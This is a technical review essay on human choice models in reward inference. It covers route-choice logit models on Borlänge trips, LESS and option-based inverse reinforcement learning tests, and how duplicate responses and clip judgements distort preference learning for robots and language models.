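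Recursive logit has the duplicates problem too, since it is a Boltzmann model over routes. Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, address it by letting noise differ between junctions. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, one of three equally good paths splits off at the first fork, and the other two share a road to a second fork. Less noise at the second fork gives the shared road a smaller bonus for leading to two paths, so the separate path's probability rises from a third towards a half. In simple networks like this one, the model is the same as nested logit, with the shared road as the nest.

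This works only if the routes share a road before they split, so the model groups routes differently depending on the direction of travel, as action-level noise does.

Another correction, link size, doesn't have this limitation. The link size of a road is roughly the share of a trip's traffic that a preliminary model predicts will use it. Researchers add link size to the reward as a feature, and its estimated weight shows whether drivers use heavily shared roads less than the Boltzmann model predicts.

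### Car trips in a Swedish town

Mai and colleagues compared these models on 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, whose network has 3,077 junctions and 7,459 stretches of road. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of crossings. They also fitted each model to a random 80% of the trips and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this 40 times with different splits.

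| Model | Log likelihood of all trips | Typical probability of a new trip's exact route | Penalty for a crossing | Penalty for a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,304 | 3.4% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Nested recursive logit | −6,188 | 3.6% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Recursive logit with link size | −6,046 | 3.9% | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5,952 | 4.1% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

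Each typical probability is a geometric mean, calculated from the average log likelihood, and the penalties are in units of travel time. Both corrections improved the fit by far more than chance could explain, and they also improved predictions of new trips. Link size helped more than nesting, although it added only one parameter and nesting added three. Still, the best model made the typical route only about a fifth more probable than recursive logit did.

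The choice of model can also change the inferred reward, as the penalties show. Relative to travel time, the estimated dislike of crossings is over 50% larger with recursive logit than with the model that has both corrections. The estimated dislike of left turns hardly changes. So even in the same data, correcting for overlap may matter much more for some tastes than for others.

It is less clear why the corrections help. The weight on link size was negative, so drivers used heavily shared roads less than recursive logit predicted. They may have treated overlapping routes as a single alternative. But heavily shared roads are often main roads or central streets, which drivers may have disliked for reasons the features leave out, such as traffic lights.

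Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) grouped routes in Borlänge by the main roads that drivers can easily identify. In their model, routes along the same main road share part of their noise, and this fitted significantly better than path size alone. This suggests that the useful groups depend on how drivers think about the town as well as on how many metres their routes share. But as with the choices on Bobu and colleagues' map, differences in taste between people could explain the result equally well.

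A more recent paper, *A perturbed utility route choice model* (Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen, 2021), describes a traveller as choosing how to spread a flow over the whole road network, where whatever enters a junction must also leave it. The model needs neither a list of routes nor a choice at each junction. Choosing a flow is close to choosing a policy, because the flow determines how often the traveller makes each turn. Overlap between routes affects how readily travellers switch from one to another. Fosgerau and colleagues fitted the model by linear regression to 1,337,096 GPS traces, about 700 times as many trips as in the Borlänge data. Researchers can therefore account for overlap on a very large scale, but the flow is a convenient description of behaviour, and drivers needn't have it in mind.

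### Through the centre or around it

*Operational route choice methodologies for practical applications* (Kazagli, Bierlaire and de Lapparent, 2017) gives the most direct comparison of coarse and exact choices, using 239 of the longer trips in Borlänge. In its coarse model, a driver chooses to go through the town centre, go around it clockwise or anticlockwise, or avoid it altogether. If the trip crosses the river, the driver also chooses one of two bridges. Kazagli and colleagues also fitted recursive logit to the exact routes and added up its probabilities to get predictions for these coarse choices.

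The coarse model had a log likelihood of −112, against −271 for recursive logit, but most of that gap came from nine trips to which recursive logit assigned almost zero probability. Without those trips, the log likelihoods were −91 and −94. Kazagli and colleagues suspect that recursive logit may have needed more trips to cover such a detailed network.

Drivers went through the town centre on only 4 of the 181 trips that involved a choice about it, while recursive logit predicted about 23. Counting near-copies of a route separately would tend to produce this overestimate if drivers choose between coarse alternatives and the centre has many small streets, as town centres usually do.

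Drivers may also dislike the centre, perhaps because of pedestrians or traffic lights. The coarse model predicted the right number of trips through it, but this isn't evidence for either explanation. The model's reward includes a separate bonus or penalty for most of the coarse alternatives, and fitting these makes the predicted totals match the real ones almost automatically.

Even the coarse alternatives weren't independent. Putting the clockwise and anticlockwise routes in one nest improved the log likelihood from −112 to −105, with an estimated λ of about 0.42. So drivers seem to have treated the two routes as partial substitutes, although they lie on opposite sides of the centre.

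### How London taxi drivers plan

Route records show where people went but not how they planned the trip. *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2024) studied planning more directly. Licensed taxi drivers, who have memorised London's more than 26,000 streets, planned routes across the city and named each street in turn. They averaged only 1.8 seconds per street.

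Distance across the street network had little effect on how long the drivers took, though it should have had one if they had searched outwards one street at a time. The boundaries between London's regions affected their times, and changes of direction slowed them down. Griesbauer and colleagues conclude that the drivers planned hierarchically. Tomov and colleagues found something similar with their imaginary underground line, but on a far smaller map.

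Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025) report that expert drivers settle difficult decisions in advance (*Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*). According to the University of York, the drivers consider the whole network and prioritize the most important junctions on a route.

This is good evidence that experts don't plan a long route in the order they drive it, but weaker evidence about what they choose between. A driver might think about a major junction first because they are choosing between parts of the city, or because that is where the few exact routes they have in mind differ most. Taxi drivers are also unusual. According to the University of York's account, most people plan street by street. If that is right, the best evidence for coarse planning in a real city comes from people who plan differently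 from ordinary drivers.

### Routes that drivers never considered

Researchers who study real trips rarely know which routes the driver considered. Zimmermann and Frejinger show with simulated drivers that this can reverse the sign of an inferred reward weight. The drivers chose among 15 routes, with a weight of −2 on travel time. When the researcher's choice set contained all 15 routes, the estimated weight was −2.15. When it contained only five of them, plus whichever one the driver took, the estimate was +3.35, as if drivers enjoyed delays. A slower route entered the smaller set only when a driver took it, so it appeared to be chosen every time it was available.

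Zimmermann and Frejinger also simulated drivers who never considered the three slowest routes. A model that included all 15 routes still gave a good estimate, −2.04, so they argue that a choice set that is too large does less harm than one that is too small. But those three routes were so slow that hardly anyone would have taken them. The simulation doesn't cover drivers who overlook a route they would have preferred.

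Suppose a driver always takes the main road instead of the back streets. They may like the main road, they may think of all the back streets as one unattractive alternative, or they may not know that the back streets lead anywhere. Even if a model fits better because it groups the back streets together, we can't tell from that which explanation is true.

Records from many trips can help distinguish a dislike of a road from the effect of overlap between routes. The Borlänge data include 1,420 combinations of start and destination. Drivers who dislike a road should avoid it on every trip, whereas the effect of overlap depends on how many routes share the road on a given trip. This works only if the features include everything drivers care about and drivers have much the same tastes.

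Road closures would be a stronger test, because they remove one alternative without changing the others. In one of Mai and colleagues' examples, six routes form two groups of three. Closing the most popular route makes the others in its group 151% more likely and those in the other group 93% more likely, while the Boltzmann model predicts a rise of about 81% for all five. But differences in taste could produce a similar pattern, since people who used the closed route probably liked that part of town. Researchers would therefore need to follow the same drivers for weeks before and after the closure. Drivers who had already used several of the routes would be especially informative, because they knew about those routes.

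## Tests of reward inference with simulated people and a robot arm

Researchers who study real drivers rarely know what the drivers want, so they may not notice when a model that fits the routes better infers the wrong reward. With simulated people, researchers set the reward and can check whether a robot recovers it. Bobu and colleagues did this for clusters of trajectories, and Cundy and Filan did it for options.

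### Each model on its own data

Bobu and colleagues used a two-by-two design. A simulated person produced demonstrations according to either LESS or the Boltzmann model, and a robot then inferred the reward using one of the same two models. They ran each of the four combinations 1,200 times, with 150 random seeds for each of eight true rewards. They scored each run by the probability the robot assigned to the true reward at the end.

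The robot scored higher on average when it used the model that had produced the demonstrations. The test for this pattern, an interaction between the two factors, gave F(1,1199) = 965, far more than chance could explain. But F grows with the number of runs, and simulations are easy to run in large numbers, so a large F doesn't by itself show a large advantage. If the test compared scores within each run, as the 1,199 degrees of freedom suggest, the average advantage of the matching model was about √(965/1200), or 0.9 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the wrong model could still have done better in many runs.

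The simulation shows that the choice of model affects the inferred reward. It can't show which model describes people, because the researchers programmed half the simulated people to follow LESS. The result is equally a reason not to use LESS on people who follow the Boltzmann model. To choose between the models, a designer needs evidence from real people, such as the online study with the extra routes, but that study was too small to settle the matter.

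Other simulations also suggest that assuming the wrong human model can harm reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know what kind of mistakes a simulated person makes with robots that always assume the Boltzmann model. It reports that, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation, assuming the wrong model mattered far more than which mistakes the person made. In one of its examples, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom, and a short-sighted person goes to the bottom because they can't see the top reward. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

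### When the wrong model scores higher

Bobu and colleagues look closely at two sets of demonstrations to explain how the two models differ. Both sets came from true rewards that ran against the general trend, so they help explain the exceptions as well as the trend itself. The researchers attribute the difference to over-learning in sparse regions and under-learning in crowded ones.

Over-learning can raise a robot's score. Take the earlier example with one trajectory in cluster L and three in cluster R, where θ₁ means that the person prefers L and θ₂ that they prefer R, by one unit of reward. Suppose the person really chooses between clusters and gives one demonstration. Averaged over the demonstrations they might give, the probability that the robot assigns to the truth is:

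| What the person wants | Robot that assumes cluster choice | Robot that assumes the Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.607 | 0.694 |
| R | 0.607 | 0.510 |
| Average of the two | 0.607 | 0.602 |

The robot with the wrong model does better when the person prefers L, because it is biased towards L to begin with. It does worse when they prefer R, and slightly worse overall.

The score also favours overconfidence. A robot that became completely certain of θ₁ after any demonstration in L, and of θ₂ after any in R, would be right 73% of the time and so score 0.73. That is higher than both robots in the table, even though one of them has exactly the right model of the person. The logarithm of the probability would be a fairer score, because it carries a severe penalty for being certain and wrong. With that score, no other robot can do better on average than one with the right human model and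 the right initial beliefs.

So a higher probability for the true reward doesn't always mean better inference. The averages over eight rewards are more informative than the result for any one of them, but a robot that is more confident than the evidence justifies can still score better on them. For a robot that has to decide whether to ask for help, being appropriately uncertain matters as much as ranking the true reward first.

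### Features hidden from the robot

In these simulations, when the robot and the simulated person both used LESS, they judged similarity in the same way. Real robots won't have this advantage, so Bobu and colleagues ran another simulation in which they hid from the robot some of the features that the person used.

The example with L and R shows why this matters. Suppose the robot's features make the three trajectories in R look identical, but the person also notices something else, such as which side of a chair each one passes. To the person, R may then be two or three separate alternatives. After a demonstration in L, the correct odds in favour of θ₁ depend on how many:

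| Alternatives the person sees in R | Correct odds for θ₁ | Odds from a LESS robot | Odds from a Boltzmann robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 2.72 | 4.35 |

If the hidden feature splits R into just two alternatives, the Boltzmann robot's odds are already closer to the correct ones. They are too high by a factor of 1.17, while the LESS robot's are too low by a factor of 1.36. With a larger cluster, the two robots' odds would differ more, and the LESS robot's could still be closer after a few such splits.

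A designer who knows that some features are missing therefore can't assume that LESS is the safer choice. Its safety depends on whether the missing features separate many trajectories that the robot treats as copies. Omitting a feature that hardly varies within clusters does little harm, even if the person pays close attention to it.

### A taxi driver with useful habits

Cundy and Filan tested what happens when a person chooses among options but the observer assumes they choose single actions. They adapted a standard problem in which a taxi driver on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to another. Each move earns a reward of −1, each failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger earns −10, and a successful delivery earns 20.

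The observer knows all this, but not which squares, up to five of them, are free to enter, and has to work that out from the driver's trips. The free squares might be quiet streets, or streets the driver enjoys. Cundy and Filan put the number of possible reward functions at about 6.7 million, but they seem to have counted each set of squares once for every order in which it could be listed. There are 68,406 different sets of up to five squares.

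In earlier work with this grid, the driver usually had options that led exactly to the landmarks. Cundy and Filan instead gave the driver options that led to squares next to two of the landmarks, as in the detour past work. Going through the neighbouring square adds at most two steps to a trip, so these habits are good but not perfect.

The first test gave BIHRL the driver's options and compared it with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which models the driver as choosing one action at a time. Over five trips, BIHRL continued to assign high probability to the true reward, while the probability assigned by the ordinary method fell toward zero.

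More data usually helps when behaviour is noisy, but here it can make the inference worse, because every trip can contain the same misleading pattern. The driver keeps passing through the square next to the landmark, and an observer who assumes the driver chooses one move at a time explains this by supposing that squares on the detour carry no penalty. Suppose each trip is twice as likely under a false reward as under the true one. If the two rewards are equally probable at first, the probability of the true one falls to 0.33 after one trip, 0.11 after three and 0.03 after five.

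In practice, an observer won't be told the driver's options. In a second test, Cundy and Filan's program considered all 697 sets of up to three options, including the empty set, with each option leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. The program sampled combinations of a reward and a set of options, more often choosing those that explained the trips better. After five trips, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the ordinary method gave it less than 0.03.

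With so many possible rewards, even a probability of 0.03 may be much higher than the true reward had at the start. The difference between the methods is still striking, since they used the same five trips. It suggests that an observer needn't know someone's habits exactly if it has a reasonable list of possible habits.

Like the LESS simulation, this one can't show that people choose among options, because the driver followed the model that BIHRL assumes. The gap in the first test might also have been larger or smaller with other rewards or trips, since Cundy and Filan drew all five trips from a driver with one reward. The error bars show only how much the result varied between runs of the search program. Both probabilities in the second test depend on the assumption that the observer knew the driver's noise level, a β of 0.8.

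Cundy and Filan didn't report the reverse test, in which BIHRL interprets a driver who has no multi-step options. BIHRL would probably do quite well, because it includes the ordinary model as a possibility and could learn from enough trips that the driver has no such options. It would do worse if the driver had an option missing from its list, such as stopping in the middle of the grid.

The search would also have to become much faster. Cundy and Filan say it won't scale to the 150 options that best fitted the Wikispeedia players, and real people have habits that are harder to describe than "go to this square".

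### Twelve people and a mug

Bobu and colleagues also tested LESS with demonstrations from real people. Twelve participants showed a seven-joint robot arm how to carry a mug in three tasks, including one with a laptop. The program inferred the reward using a random sample of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. The researchers wanted to know how much the inferred reward depended on which trajectories were in the sample.

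They measured the disagreement between beliefs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two beliefs P and Q, this is

D(P, Q) = Σ P(θ) · log(P(θ)/Q(θ))

summing over every possible θ. It is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart.

When the robot learned from a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model on small samples, but the advantage had disappeared by 300 trajectories. On their poster, Bobu and colleagues describe inference with LESS as more robust without mentioning this limit. When they pooled all the demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

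A simplified example suggests why LESS might help with small samples. Suppose half of all possible trajectories pass to the left of the laptop. In a sample of 10, chance might put seven on the left or only three, and the Boltzmann model would treat that side as larger or smaller accordingly. LESS largely cancels these imbalances because it divides by the density in the sample. The imbalances tend to shrink as the sample grows, so there is less to correct.

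However, LESS has its own sampling problem. Suppose 1% of trajectories form a separate cluster, such as those that lift the mug over the laptop. LESS gives this cluster about as much weight as any other with the same reward if the sample includes even one of its trajectories, but no weight if it includes none. The Boltzmann model gives the cluster little weight either way, so missing it matters less.

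| Trajectories in the sample | Typical error in the share passing on the left | Chance that the rare cluster is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | less than 0.1% |

The first kind of accident mainly affects the Boltzmann model and the second mainly affects LESS, so which model is more consistent should depend on the task and on how the program generates its sample. Pooling demonstrations can also magnify sampling errors. If the robot interprets 12 demonstrations using the same sample, an error in the denominator enters the calculation 12 times. This may partly explain why LESS lost its advantage, but not why the Boltzmann model did better.

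A robot's inferences can be consistent without being accurate. A robot that ignored every demonstration and kept its initial belief would be perfectly consistent but learn nothing. If people choose between clusters, a Boltzmann robot with a million sampled trajectories may give the same wrong answer every time, because a larger sample removes chance variation but not the bias towards crowded regions.

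The measure also tends to favour cautious beliefs. If one sample gives θ₁ a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45, the KL divergence is 0.02. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89, which are also ten percentage points apart, it is 0.08. A model that draws weaker conclusions from a demonstration can therefore seem more robust because it is less certain.

The researchers did not know the participants' true rewards, so they could not measure accuracy. The robot arm study shows that the choice between LESS and the Boltzmann model affects what a real robot infers, but it does not show which inferences were closer to what people wanted.

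### What researchers have tested since

The BIHRL tests date from 2018 and the LESS tests from 2020. LESS won a best paper award at the 2020 International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, according to the project's web page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020). Freedman and colleagues soon cited indifference between similar options as one of several improvements to the usual human model. No published study seems to repeat either comparison with real people whose rewards are known.

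Researchers have more often changed the noise in the Boltzmann model than the unit of choice. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), seven people demonstrated five different rewards in a grid world with slippery controls. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the person's behaviour under the other four. This produced better inferred rewards than setting β to 1. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary by state, since a person can be careful in one place and careless in another. Both changes are sensible, but the model still gives extra probability to groups of near-identical options.

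Work with options has also continued, though often with a different aim. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) presents a method for recovering a policy with several levels from demonstrations that don't mark where one option ends and the next begins. The method is meant to reproduce complex skills, which a robot could do very well, detours included, without inferring whether the person wanted the detours.

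Zandonati and colleagues come closer to testing inferred intentions. They gave their two-level system four long tasks on a real robot arm, such as sorting and tidying objects, and checked whether it had found the rule behind each demonstration. It recovered the rule in three of the four tasks from a single demonstration. With three demonstrations, it succeeded in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% for a version that didn't score how rational the demonstrations were. This is good evidence for modelling the person as roughly rational, but not for the two levels of choice.

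*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if the human model leaves them out. Hong and Bhatia also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, even a rough improvement in the unit of choice limits how wrong the reward can be.

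Predicting people better may not be enough to improve reward inference. Adding options to the model of Wikispeedia players improved its fit far more than it improved inference of their targets. Laidlaw and Dragan reasonably expect their policy model to improve reward inference because it predicts people better, but researchers need to test the inferred reward directly.

In a recent study of a very similar task, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Since the researchers had set the goals, they could score the inferred reward by how well the trajectories with the highest inferred reward met those goals.

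Merker and colleagues keep the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories but give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(ξ))

Here φᵢ is the value of the ith feature, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it while demonstrating. If someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about that distance (θᵢ near 0) or may have been concentrating on the mug (βᵢ near 0). Either explanation fits the demonstrations, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

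Merker and colleagues interpreted these new demonstrations in two ways. When they put extra weight on the feature the robot had named, the demonstrations raised the score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test trajectories. When they weighted every feature equally, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. The differences are small, but they show that changing only the human model can determine whether real demonstrations make a robot better or worse. Learning also varied from run to run, so the researchers repeated it 100 times and used the median.

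Researchers could run the missing test of LESS on the same recordings by inferring a reward with both LESS and the Boltzmann model, using the same sampled trajectories, and checking which reward is closer to the goals participants were given. The result would still depend on how the researchers weigh those goals against each other. Two people who both want to keep the mug upright and avoid the laptop may disagree about how much tilt is acceptable for another ten centimetres of distance from the laptop.

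## Pairwise comparisons, in robotics and in language models

Researchers can show people two robot movements and ask which they prefer, instead of asking them to guide the robot's arm. Developers of language models do the same with two responses to a prompt. They then train the model to produce the kind of response people prefer, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To fit a reward to these preferences, they usually assume that people choose between the two alternatives, A and B, according to the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1.

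In a pairwise comparison, the person sees the whole choice set, so near-copies of A that aren't shown can't take choices away from B. When A and B come from different clusters, the Boltzmann model and pure cluster choice predict the same answer, because each cluster has only one member on the screen. Near-copies cause problems again when people choose from longer lists, or when developers pool the answers of people with different tastes.

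### Choosing from longer lists

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA* (independence of irrelevant alternatives), illustrate the problem with three messages that each guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Like the red bus, "feline" duplicates an existing option. If half of all people prefer dogs, adding "feline" shouldn't change the share who choose "dog", but the Boltzmann model cuts that share to a third.

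In training, this error ends up in the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer cats and pick between "cat" and "feline" at random. Then "cat" and "feline" each get 30% of the choices, and "dog" gets 40%. To match these shares, the reward for "dog" has to be higher than the reward for "cat" by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. A language model trained to maximise this reward will guess "dog", although most people prefer cats. If people had seen only "dog" and "cat", the reward for "cat" would have been higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

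The lists often come from the language model that the developers are training, which makes matters worse. If the model already favours the popular kind of response, it fills the lists with versions of that response, and these split the vote. Xu and colleagues derive the point at which this reverses the result. The popular kind gets the higher reward only if people choose it more often than they would by picking at random from the lists. Suppose 80% of the model's responses are about cats, and consider only lists that contain both animals:

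| Responses in each list | Share of people who must prefer cats for cats to get the higher reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 60% |
| 4 | more than 66% |
| 10 | more than 78% |

With lists of four, a 60% majority is too small. Given enough data, the trained model would then talk only about dogs.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices might help. This doesn't work if the pairs only record that the chosen message beat each of the others. The 40% of people who choose "dog" each produce two wins for dogs over cats, while the other 60% each produce one win for cats over dogs. Dogs win by 0.8 to 0.6, the same ratio of 4 to 3 as before. Asking people to rank the whole list would solve the problem, because each cat lover would place both cat messages above "dog", and cats would win by 1.2 to 0.8.

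Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a real reward model, using answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. One training set used pairs with one answer from each model, and the other used lists of four with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both sets, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but the one trained on lists of four did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. In those lists, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

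This clearly shows what the training method does with such choices. It doesn't show that people choose this way, because GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise.

Some training methods have the same problem even when people only compare pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, aims for a language model whose responses reflect the variety of people's tastes, and uses the log of a message's probability as its reward. If 60% of people prefer cats, each message about cats has to be 1.5 times as probable as each message about dogs. With ten possible messages about each animal, the model talks about cats 60% of the time. With ten about cats and a hundred about dogs, that falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues suspect this method would favour long responses, since there are more ways to phrase a long message than a short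 one. Possible responses are unevenly spread in the same way as a robot arm's possible movements.

### Copies in pooled comparisons

Near-copies of a response can change what an ordinary reward model learns, even when the data consists only of pairwise comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) borrows an idea from voting theory, where a good rule shouldn't elect a different candidate just because someone similar to an existing candidate has entered the race. The paper calls a training method robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. The new response's reward must also be within δ of the reward of the response it resembles. The definition assumes enough data that the share of comparisons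 each response wins matches people's real preferences.

The standard method fails this test. It chooses the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable, with a penalty for very large rewards. When every pair of responses appears equally often, this ranks responses by their average win rate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023. A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so duplicating one of them can change the ranking.

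In Procaccia and colleagues' example, 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Each person follows the Boltzmann model, so they occasionally go against their own ranking. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Counting each response as tied with itself, the average win rates are:

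| Response | With one copy of c | With two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The second copy of c is another easy opponent for b and another difficult one for a, so b overtakes a. People's preferences haven't changed, and no individual comparison has become misleading. The reversal happens because people disagree, and no single set of rewards can reproduce all the win rates. If everyone had the same reward function and followed the Boltzmann model, one set of rewards would fit every pair, and the extra copy would make almost no difference.

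Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If the two copies of c split the weight that c had alone, the average win rates of a and b stay at 0.53 and 0.50, and a stays ahead.

For example, if the possible responses fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25 and the others have 0.375 each. If a near-copy of one of those others is added a tenth of a side away, the copy and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, so the balance between different kinds of response hardly changes. But the weight is split very unevenly between them, with 0.395 for the copy and 0.025 for the original. Procaccia and colleagues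 prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if people's rewards change smoothly from one response to the next.

The weights serve a similar purpose to the density in LESS. They don't require a bandwidth, but developers still have to choose how to measure the distance between responses and where the space of possible responses ends.

The weighting worked as intended in a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also stood in for three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. When the researchers added near-copies, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under the standard method, while the rewards for all three topics stayed about the same with the weights. Procaccia and colleagues say that this doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice. The test also gives no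 evidence about how human annotators group responses, because the theory is about how an algorithm should handle repeated responses, whatever the annotators were thinking. An annotator who weighs every word and one who notices only the topic could produce the same data. Pitis's proposal to group paraphrases by nested logit does model the choice itself, but Pitis describes its use in preference training as an open direction.

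Pooling has other difficulties even after the effect of copies is removed. Suppose people choose a over b in a third of comparisons. Everyone might slightly prefer b, with a reward ln 2 higher than a's. Or half the people might prefer b so strongly that they nearly always choose it, while the other half choose a two thirds of the time. The average reward for b relative to a is much higher in the second case, but the pooled answers are the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover people's average reward from such data.

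### What a judgement of a clip refers to

A robot's full trajectory can take a long time to watch, so researchers often ask people to compare short clips. It isn't obvious whether people are judging only what happens in each clip, what it will lead to, or how well the robot chose its actions.

Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. This total is the partial return:

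partial return = Σ r(s, a), summing over every step in the clip

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by their regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V(s) is the most reward that the robot could still collect from state s. Both models use the Boltzmann form. The probability of preferring clip A is

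partial-return model: 1 / (1 + exp(partial return of B − partial return of A))

regret model: 1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B))

Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away:

| Clip | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
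| Away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent, while the regret model gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being chosen. Most people would surely pick the first clip. An observer who assumed the partial-return model would have to explain that choice by supposing that steps towards the goal are less unpleasant in themselves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a robot makes this mistake.

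The regret model brings back the problem of the unknown choice set. V(start) is the reward of the best route from the starting point, and nobody shows that route to the person. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut may think a robot that doesn't take it is doing well. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

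In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), people judge a clip by adding the reward in it to the value they expect from the state where it ends, even if that expectation is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models choices with the same formula. If a person wrongly believes that a door leads to the goal, they may prefer a clip in which the robot approaches the door. An observer who assumes the person knows the building would conclude that the person likes the door. Allowing for mistaken expectations makes inference harder, because the observer has to separate what people want from what they expect.

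### When the two models agree

Suppose both clips start in the same state, both run until the task is over, and chance plays no part. Partial return and regret then lead to the same predictions, because V(start) is the same for both clips and V(end) is zero. This is a good reason to show people complete trajectories when the trajectories are short enough. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for comparisons of complete trajectories partly to avoid relying on the wrong model of how people judge clips. They test their method with simulated answers.

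The difference also largely disappears in ordinary preference training for language models, which treats a whole response as a single action. It could return if people judge part of a response, or one message in a long conversation. For example, if a step in a mathematical argument is correct but doesn't help reach the conclusion, an annotator might approve of it for being correct or reject it for being useless.

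When chance is involved, the models can predict different preferences even between complete trajectories. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. Someone who judges by partial return prefers the win to the safe action, and the safe action to the loss. Someone who judges by regret likes the win and the loss equally, and prefers both to the safe action. If the prize drops to 9, the risky action becomes the worse decision, and the person who judges by regret prefers the safe action. The person who judges by partial return still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, so if they answer without noise, we can't tell from their comparisons whether they would want the robot to gamble.

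### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who had learned to play a delivery game. The player moves a van around a grid of 100 squares and loses a small amount for each move. The player gains 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the game. The researchers taught participants these rewards as sums of money, let them drive the van, and then asked them to compare pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

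The regret model was clearly better at predicting these answers, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the person's actual answer of 57% under the regret model, 54% under partial return and 50% under guessing. Much of what people did therefore remained unexplained, even by the regret model.

A second analysis gives more direct evidence that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a correlation of about 0.3, p < 0.0001). With about 180 comparisons or more, a van trained on either model's inferred reward drove almost perfectly, but with about 20 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had added some pairs specifically to help the partial-return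 model, and without them it produced driving worse than random moves.

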